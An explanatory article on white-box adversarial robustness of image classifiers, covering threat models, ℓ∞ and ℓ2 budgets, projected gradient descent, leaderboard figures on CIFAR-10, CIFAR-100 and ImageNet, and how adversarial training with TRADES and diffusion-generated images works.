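# White-box adversarial robustness of image classifiers and the gap below 80 percent accuracy

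## What does white-box robust accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The usual measure of its quality is natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

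Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them, within stated limits, to cause errors. The attack is white-box if the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and defence, and can compute its gradients. Robust accuracy is much lower than natural accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, the best natural accuracy was about 100 percent and the best previous robust accuracy was barely more than 70 percent. Their own work raised the robust figure by about three points.

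### The threat model

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

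On the standard image benchmarks, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. The white-box assumption that the attacker knows the model, including its weights, follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The assumption also makes a large difference to measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attack, then tested it on adversarial examples that the same seven-step attack had computed on different networks. Its accuracy was 50.0 percent on examples computed on the network itself, 64.2 percent on those from an independently trained copy, and 86.0 percent on those from a copy trained only on natural images, close to its natural accuracy of 87.3 percent. Because an attacker without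 the weights is weaker, white-box accuracy is the more cautious figure to quote.

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the image. One of the two common measures of that change is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3 percent of the full range.

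The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range or make smaller changes to many values. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the budget allows a shift of only about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Robust accuracy in ℓ2 and robust accuracy in ℓ∞ therefore measure different things, even for the same classifier and images.

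Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit, so robustness to norm-bounded changes does not make a system secure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could repaint the background while leaving the digit legible.

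Researchers keep playing this game because it is a small, precisely defined case of the general problem of making a model reliable on the worst input it could receive. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to that problem. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion. They also consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails against norm-bounded changes will fail under more realistic threat models. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the game the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple to work with. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to such changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

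### Three datasets and their budgets

Most published figures come from three collections of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky, who created CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 of the images used for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so a classifier gets 500 training images per class instead of 5,000 and must distinguish maples from oaks and otters from beavers.

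ImageNet is much larger. It has more than 1.2 million images of 256 × 256 pixels in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made it the standard test of object recognition.

The usual budgets are those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced.

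| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Colour values per image | Classes | Test images on RobustBench | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256, though models differ | 196,608 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard, with a budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues drew a fixed random sample of 5,000 from the 50,000 validation images, because running strong attacks on all of them would take too long. They let each model use its own input resolution but apply the same budget of 4/255 to all of them, so attackers can change more pixel values for some models than for others.

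Croce and colleagues used perturbation budgets from earlier work, which had set them low enough that no allowed change would alter an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues dispute that this holds for every CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 8/255.

### An average of worst cases

Let f be the classifier, x₁ to x_N the test images, y₁ to y_N their correct labels, and δ a change to an image. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

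robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum runs over all changes within the budget, so an image scores 1 only if every one of them leaves the label correct. Robust accuracy is the average of these scores over the test set. Making no change (δ = 0) is within the budget, so an image the classifier already gets wrong scores 0, and robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy. If a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 unchanged images, and some allowed change can flip the label of another 2,500, its robust accuracy is 70 percent.

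Robust accuracy covers the worst case only near each labelled photograph. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat this kind of average as a proxy for the worst loss over every input the model could meet. Nobody can search all of those inputs, and most have no known correct label. Near a labelled photograph, the search is bounded, and the label is known if the perturbation budget is small enough.

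The formula ignores how many of the allowed changes succeed. One is enough for an image to count as a failure, so a defence that leaves only a few rare failures around each image scores zero, the same as no defence. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects to this and proposes measuring how hard the failures are to find. In ℓ2, for instance, it uses the average angle between a random direction and a successful change. Averaging over images also hides how they differ in vulnerability. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90 percent at 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. An image that can be misclassified with a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that requires the full budget.

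### How small changes add up

A change of 8 levels in 255 looks harmless, but the attacker can make it in thousands of places at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". To push the total up, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each value contributes ε times the size of its weight, and all the contributions have the same sign, so the total moves by

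ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so the score moves by about 0.96, with each value contributing only a tiny fraction of that. Any image with a score between −0.96 and 0 changes from "dog" to "cat". The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the maximum change to each input stays at ε.

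Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value randomly moves up or down by ε, the score typically moves by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than under the attack. An adversary can therefore easily fool a classifier that noise barely affects. Training on noise hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one type of network mislabelled 89.4 percent of adversarial handwritten digits after ordinary training and 86.2 percent after training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel.

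For a linear classifier, this attack is exactly the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent at a large ε of 0.25. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how deep networks' outputs change along a line through an image and found more non-linearity in the attack direction than in random ones, which contradicts the idea that the network behaves linearly around each image. The linear example therefore proves that many tiny changes are enough to cause errors, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

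Classifiers that haven't been trained to resist attacks fail under them. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a common type of convolutional network, at 94.78 percent natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, below the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

### Projected gradient descent

Against a non-linear network the attacker has to search for a good change, and the basic method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

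xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) ) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps. Each update consists of three operations.

1. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose, and keep only its sign. The size does not matter here, since in ℓ∞ each value has its own allowance and the attacker may as well use all of it.
2. Step: move every value by α in the direction of its sign, up or down.
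3. Project (the Π in the formula): pull any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest point inside it.

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 when they attack images during training. If we ignore the random start, a colour value that begins at 120 reaches 128 after four steps, provided the sign of its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the sign later turns negative because changes elsewhere in the image have altered the gradient, the value moves back down. In ℓ2 the attack is similar, but each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change when it grows too long.

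With a single step of size ε and no random start, PGD becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear case. More steps let the attacker follow the curvature of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

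### Why a measured value is an upper bound

Any attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. A successful attack is conclusive for that image, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the classifier and see the wrong label. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others, so the measured accuracy is equal to or higher than the true one.

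Checking every allowed change to an image is infeasible. With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed variants at 8/255. More efficient exact methods do not scale to large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. For some images, a mathematical proof can show that no allowed change alters the label. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with both such a proof and a correct label, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the true value lies between it and the upper bound. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bounds because they consider these typically much closer to the truth.

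How close the measured accuracy is to the worst case depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3 percent. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent against FGSM, which takes a single step, 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent against twenty. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would have found the worst case, and more steps would not have lowered the accuracy further. On RobustBench, which uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, the entry for the same paper has a natural accuracy of 87.14 percent and a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent.

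## How high are the best figures, and where does the 80 percent line hold?

No classifier has a verified robust accuracy above 80 percent on any of the three ℓ∞ benchmarks. Among classifiers without built-in randomness, the highest figures that have not been overturned are 75.0 percent on CIFAR-10, 44.1 percent on CIFAR-100 and 71.0 percent on ImageNet. RobustBench listed none of those three models in spring 2026, and the best models it did list scored 73.7, 42.7 and 59.7 percent. But on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best models have been above 80 percent since 2020.

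RobustBench publishes two robust accuracies for each model. One is the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The other, called the best known robust accuracy, is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced so far, including attacks submitted by outside researchers. Every measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lower number is the better estimate.

Bartoldson and colleagues lead the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) leads on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, and *MIMIR* (2023) leads on ImageNet. Wu, Song and colleagues report higher figures for both CIFAR datasets in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, as do Wang, Li and colleagues for ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Values in the table are percentages, and a dash marks a value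 the source does not give.

| Benchmark | Work | Network | Natural | AutoAttack | Best known | Place and date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 | Leaderboard, 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | – | Own paper, 2025 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 | Leaderboard, 3 April 2026 |
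| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 82.45 | 44.07 | – | Own paper, 2025 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | *MIMIR* | Swin-L | 78.62 | – | 59.68 | RobustBench model tables, May 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | – | Own paper, 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 84.97 | RobustBench model tables, May 2026 |
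| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 97.00 | 86.06 | – | Own paper, 2025 |

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The leading model on the list misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 1,997. To reach 80 percent accuracy under attack, a model with the same natural accuracy would have to classify 629 of those 1,997 images correctly.

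Most defended models are much weaker than the leader. Only four others on the list have a best known accuracy above 70 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, reports an average AutoAttack accuracy of 53.44 percent for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. Its top figure, 75.28 percent, is the AutoAttack result for a model called MeanSparse. A better attack has since lowered that model's accuracy to 73.10 percent.

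The 74.97 percent of Wu and colleagues comes from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another, where a WideResNet slides small filters across it. They advertise a gain of 3.9 points, which they measured against 71.07 percent, the top of the leaderboard when they did most of their experiments. Compared with Bartoldson and colleagues, who took first place in July 2024, the lead is 1.26 points, or 126 test images. (The main results table in the paper has 74.94 percent instead of 74.97.)

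Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the leaderboard has no outside evaluation of their ViT-L/2. Their smaller ViT-B/2, for which they report 71.31 percent, has some indirect support. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained the same architecture on the same amount of synthetic data, with one extra term in the loss, and got 72.03 percent. They also list accuracies for the original ViT-B/2 at two budgets that Wu and colleagues had not reported. This suggests that other groups can reproduce the ViT-B/2 result.

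A steep fall would still be surprising. The ViT-L/2 is a plain network that Wu and colleagues trained adversarially, on adversarial examples recomputed against the current model throughout training. For plain WideResNets trained this way, the best known accuracy on RobustBench is at most 0.1 points below the AutoAttack figure. The large corrections on the list are mostly for models with unusual added components.

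### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The leaderboard's best models have natural accuracies of 75.22 percent on CIFAR-100 and 78.62 percent on ImageNet, so they would fall below 80 percent even if every attack failed. Natural accuracy above 80 percent is possible on both datasets, since Bunzel lists ordinary classifiers at 96.08 percent on CIFAR-100 and 91.00 percent on ImageNet.

The attack also lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-100. The leading model there loses 32.6 points, compared with 20.0 points for the CIFAR-10 leader, although the image size and budget are the same. One likely reason is that with 100 classes, many of them alike, more wrong answers are close to the right one.

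Higher natural accuracy has done little to raise robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 is 7.2 points ahead of the leaderboard's best model on unaltered CIFAR-100 images but only 1.4 points ahead under attack. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 83.08 percent natural accuracy on RobustBench, but its best known robust accuracy is 41.80 percent, slightly below the leader's.

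*MIMIR* ranks first on ImageNet in the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software. A network from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) is second at 59.56 percent, a difference of six images out of 5,000. Both networks are Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million parameters.

AdvXL, the method of Wang and colleagues, is more than 11 points ahead of them. Its largest network has about a billion parameters and reaches 71.0 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, on 5,000 validation images as RobustBench prescribes. A smaller version reaches 69.8 percent. The largest network has a natural accuracy of 83.9 percent, so it could lose at most 3.9 points under attack and stay at 80 percent, but it loses 12.9.

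The main difference from the listed models is the training data. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench used no additional images. Wang and colleagues added DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. They limited the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a weak attack, but training still took about twelve times the computation of the previous best model.

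Their intermediate results, measured with 20-step PGD, suggest that a larger network helps little without more data. Replacing a ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-H/14 raised robust accuracy from 52.5 to 54.9 percent when both trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT-H/14 reached 60.5 percent with ImageNet-21K, a superset of about 13 million images, and 68.2 percent with DataComp-1B. Those last two runs also trained for longer, so the data do not account for the whole gain. In a separate comparison with the same number of training samples, moving a ViT-L/16 from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points.

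Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it still classified 70.4 percent of the images correctly under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. The best earlier model in their comparison scored 56.2 percent.

Part of AdvXL's lead may come from larger inputs. Wang and colleagues cite one older network at 57.7 percent with 224 × 224 images and 59.4 percent with 320 × 320 images, and they finished AdvXL's training at 336 × 336. An effect of that size would explain only a point or two of the lead. The 71.0 percent on ImageNet is not comparable with the 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet budget is half as large.

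### Why the ℓ2 benchmark is above 80 percent

The earliest CIFAR-10 model above 80 percent in the ℓ2 table of Croce and colleagues scores 80.53 percent and comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Six models in that table are now above 80 percent. The paper's best ℓ∞ model scores 65.87 percent, so the two benchmarks were already about 15 points apart in 2020.

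The linear classifier of the previous section shows why the ℓ2 budget is usually smaller in effect. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its weight, which gives a shift of

ε · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves the score by 0.28, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves it by 0.96. An ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255 would be enough to move the score by 0.28.

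The comparison reverses if the classifier relies on few values. Suppose only k of the weights are non-zero, and all k are equal. The ℓ∞ shift is then proportional to k and the ℓ2 shift to √k, and the two are equal at k = (0.5 ÷ 8/255)² ≈ 254. Below 254 values, about 8 percent of the image, the ℓ2 attacker is stronger because it can concentrate its whole budget on those values.

The ℓ2 budget is therefore easier to defend against when training targets it, but not for every network. *Better Diffusion Models* has two WideResNet-70-16 networks, and the ℓ2-trained one has 84.97 percent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞-trained one has only 69.78 percent at that budget, as Huang and colleagues report, slightly less than its 70.69 percent at ℓ∞ 8/255. Its training presumably had not prepared it for large changes to a few values.

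The best models also exceed 80 percent robust accuracy when the ℓ∞ budget is smaller. The ViT-B/2 of Huang and colleagues has a natural accuracy of 95.13 percent. Its robust accuracy is 91.74 percent at 2/255 and 72.03 percent at 8/255, so it falls below 80 percent somewhere between those budgets.

### How the CIFAR-10 record has moved

AutoAttack dates from 2020, so the RobustBench figures for earlier models were measured after those models were published. This makes the series more consistent than the accuracies each paper originally claimed. The table gives the main steps for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

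| Year | Best known robust accuracy (%) | Gain in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04 | – | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 53.08 | 9.04 | TRADES, a loss that penalises predictions for changing under attack |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 6.45 | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 6.34 | Better training settings and a larger network, with extra photographs |
| 2023 | 70.69 | 4.82 | 50 million synthetic images from a better image generator |
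| 2024 | 73.71 | 3.02 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network |

Mądry and colleagues developed the 2017 network. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES and reports its figure for a slightly smaller budget of about 7.9/255. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added the extra photographs.

*Uncovering the Limits* produced the 2020 gain of 6.34 points, roughly half of which came without a larger network. The paper also trained a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture of the previous row, and got 62.76 percent. The other half of the gain came from moving to the larger WideResNet-70-16. The 2023 record used that larger architecture again, so its gain did not depend on a bigger network, and it used no extra real photographs. The best listed model for which the leaderboard notes no additional images, real or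 synthetic, has a robust accuracy of only 58.09 percent.

Progress has slowed. The record rose by 21.8 points from 2017 to 2020, or 7.3 a year, and by 7.8 points from 2020 to 2024, or 2.0 a year. The later gains were also uneven, with the record staying at 66.56 percent from March 2021 until early 2023. Some slowing is expected as accuracy rises, because fewer errors remain, but the relative reduction in errors has slowed too. The share of test images that the best model gets wrong under attack fell by 39 percent in the first three years, from 56.0 to 34.1 percent, and by 23 percent in the next four, to 26.3 percent.

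At 2.0 points a year, the record would take a little over three years to rise from 73.71 to 80 percent. But the best figure listed on RobustBench did not change between 2024 and April 2026. Fewer submissions may partly explain this, since Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the leaderboard omits both the ViT-L/2 and AdvXL. Counting the ViT-L/2, the record has risen by 1.26 points since 2024.

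### Results from 2026

The newest results from ordinary adversarial training have not passed these figures. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42 percent on ImageNet with mid-sized networks. Compared with the same networks trained without it, their extra loss term raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on ImageNet.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher figure in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Without using adversarial examples in training, they reached 76.63 percent on CIFAR-10 and 50.44 percent on CIFAR-100, both at ℓ∞ 8/255. Their network consists of coupled oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull neighbouring units towards alignment. Before learning the class labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators alone gave 64.98 percent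 on CIFAR-10, and the prediction stage added the other 11.65 points.

These figures should not be ranked with the others because the oscillators start in random states, so the network can give different answers to the same image. Habibi and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack-rand, a version for randomised classifiers, and averaged the attack's gradients over 20 random draws. They state that their results are not directly comparable with the standard RobustBench figures. RobustBench does not accept randomised classifiers because Croce and colleagues believe that randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

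Habibi and colleagues looked for signs of this problem with attacks that need no gradients and with adversarial examples from another network. Those checks are useful, but weaker evidence than a failed attempt by other researchers to break this defence. The result also depends heavily on the dimension of the oscillators. Increasing it from 2 to 4 sharply lowered robust accuracy while raising natural accuracy. Even if the 76.63 percent figure holds up under stronger attacks, it is 3.4 points short of 80.

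## How are the most robust classifiers trained?

Huang and colleagues note that the competitive classifiers on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. During training, an attack computes adversarial examples against the current network, and the network learns to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues developed the multi-step version in 2017, and its core has barely changed. Later gains came from a different loss, far more training images, other architectures and much longer training.

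### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise a network's average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

min over θ of (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

The attacker tries to reach the inner maximum, and the trainer the outer minimum. The formula resembles the definition of robust accuracy, but it uses a loss instead of a count of correct labels because the count usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, which leaves no useful gradient for training.

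The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the network gives the correct label a probability of p. If the highest loss within the budget is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label always has more than half of the probability, so no allowed change can make another label win. This guarantee applies only to the training images, and it depends on the true maximum loss. The trainer knows only the highest loss that PGD found, which may be lower.

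### One training step

On CIFAR-10, one training step typically processes a batch of one or two thousand images.

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within the budget of 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Feed the attacked images to the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient and discard the attacked images.

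Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses ten steps of this size. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts afresh, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial example may no longer work.

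The third step treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Adjusting the weights slightly also shifts the worst change, but the loss is already at a maximum, so no small allowed shift can raise it appreciably and only the direct effect of the weights matters. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because common networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore also ran experiments and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

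They also found that the training attack has to be strong and the network large enough. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on single-step FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images.

### The TRADES loss

The leading CIFAR models use TRADES, a variant of this objective from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). The paper splits the robust error, the share of images on which the attacker succeeds, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the classifier mislabels without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that some allowed change can push across the decision boundary, changing the predicted label.

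The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

loss = CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities predicted for the attacked image x′ differ from those for x, and is zero if they are identical. The attack during training therefore searches for the change to x that most alters the predicted probabilities, without using the correct label.

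The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalises unstable predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 under attack. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence 0.23, so with β = 5 the loss is 1.24. A network that gives 0.8 in both cases has a loss of 0.22, so training favours the less confident but stable network. If β were very large, the network could minimise the loss by giving every image the same prediction, which no attack can change but which is usually wrong.

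Raising β should therefore lower natural accuracy and, up to a point, raise robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet-28-10 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Wu and colleagues ran a similar sweep for their ViT-B/2. All values are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| β | WideResNet-28-10, natural | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | ViT-B/2, natural | ViT-B/2, AutoAttack |
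|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46 | 62.32 | 95.21 | 71.22 |
| 3 | 91.83 | 63.03 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| 4 | 91.30 | 63.11 | 94.07 | 71.06 |
| 5 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 93.39 | 70.98 |
| 6 | 90.77 | 63.23 | 93.07 | 70.69 |

Raising β from 2 to 5 increased the WideResNet's robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered its natural accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered the ViT-B/2's natural accuracy by 2.1 points, while its robust accuracy stayed near 71 percent and was lowest at the largest β. Wang and colleagues trained one WideResNet-28-10 configuration five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy. If the ViT-B/2 varies as much between runs, its robust accuracies at β = 2 and β = 3 are indistinguishable, and β = 2 gives 0.9 points more natural accuracy.

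Wu and colleagues conclude that the best β depends on the architecture. But their ViT-B/2 also trained on 50 times as many generated images as the WideResNet in this comparison and for five times as long, so the architecture may not be why the best β differs.

### What a training step costs

Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, where one forward pass runs a batch of images through the network once. An ordinary training step is equivalent to about 3 forward passes, because it includes one forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much work. An adversarial step with TRADES is equivalent to about 27.

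| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the image only | 20 |
| Prediction on the unaltered images, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Predictions on the unaltered and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, over both sets of images | 4 |

Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. With K attack steps, it takes as much compute as 2K + 7 forward passes, or 13 for the three-step attack that Huang and colleagues use on ImageNet.

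Long training also increases the compute required. Wu and colleagues trained their best ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs, counting 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, as one epoch. At their reported speed of 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second, the run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

### Training images from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model called EDM to generate up to 50 million CIFAR-10 images, choosing each image's class in advance and using that class as its label. EDM was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, so the generated images add no outside data.

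Every training batch mixed real and generated images, in a ratio of 2 to 8 for the largest runs. The WideResNet-70-16 that reached 70.69 percent trained for 2,000 epochs, or 100 million images counting repeats. Each real photograph therefore appeared about 400 times, and each generated image 1.6 times on average, with a new attack each time.

The recipe also includes weight averaging and label smoothing. For weight averaging, the trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and, at each update, moves it 0.5 percent of the way towards the current weights. This copy is roughly an average over the last 200 updates, so it fluctuates less than the current weights, and it becomes the final classifier. Label smoothing changes the training target for a cat image from 100 percent "cat" to about 91 percent "cat" and 1 percent for each of the other nine classes.

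Wang and colleagues varied several of the ingredients one at a time on a WideResNet-28-10. The accuracies are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Ingredient | Change | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | None → 1 million | 84.55 → 91.13 | 54.37 → 63.35 |
| Image quality (FID) | 35.54 → 1.82 | 88.92 → 91.12 | 57.78 → 63.35 |
| Training length | 400 → 2,400 epochs | 92.54 after 2,400, from 91.45 | 63.84 → 67.30 |
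| Batch size | 128 → 2,048 images | 91.12 → 91.98 | 63.90 → 65.50 |
| Label smoothing | 0 → 0.1 | 90.40 → 91.12 | 62.83 → 63.35 |

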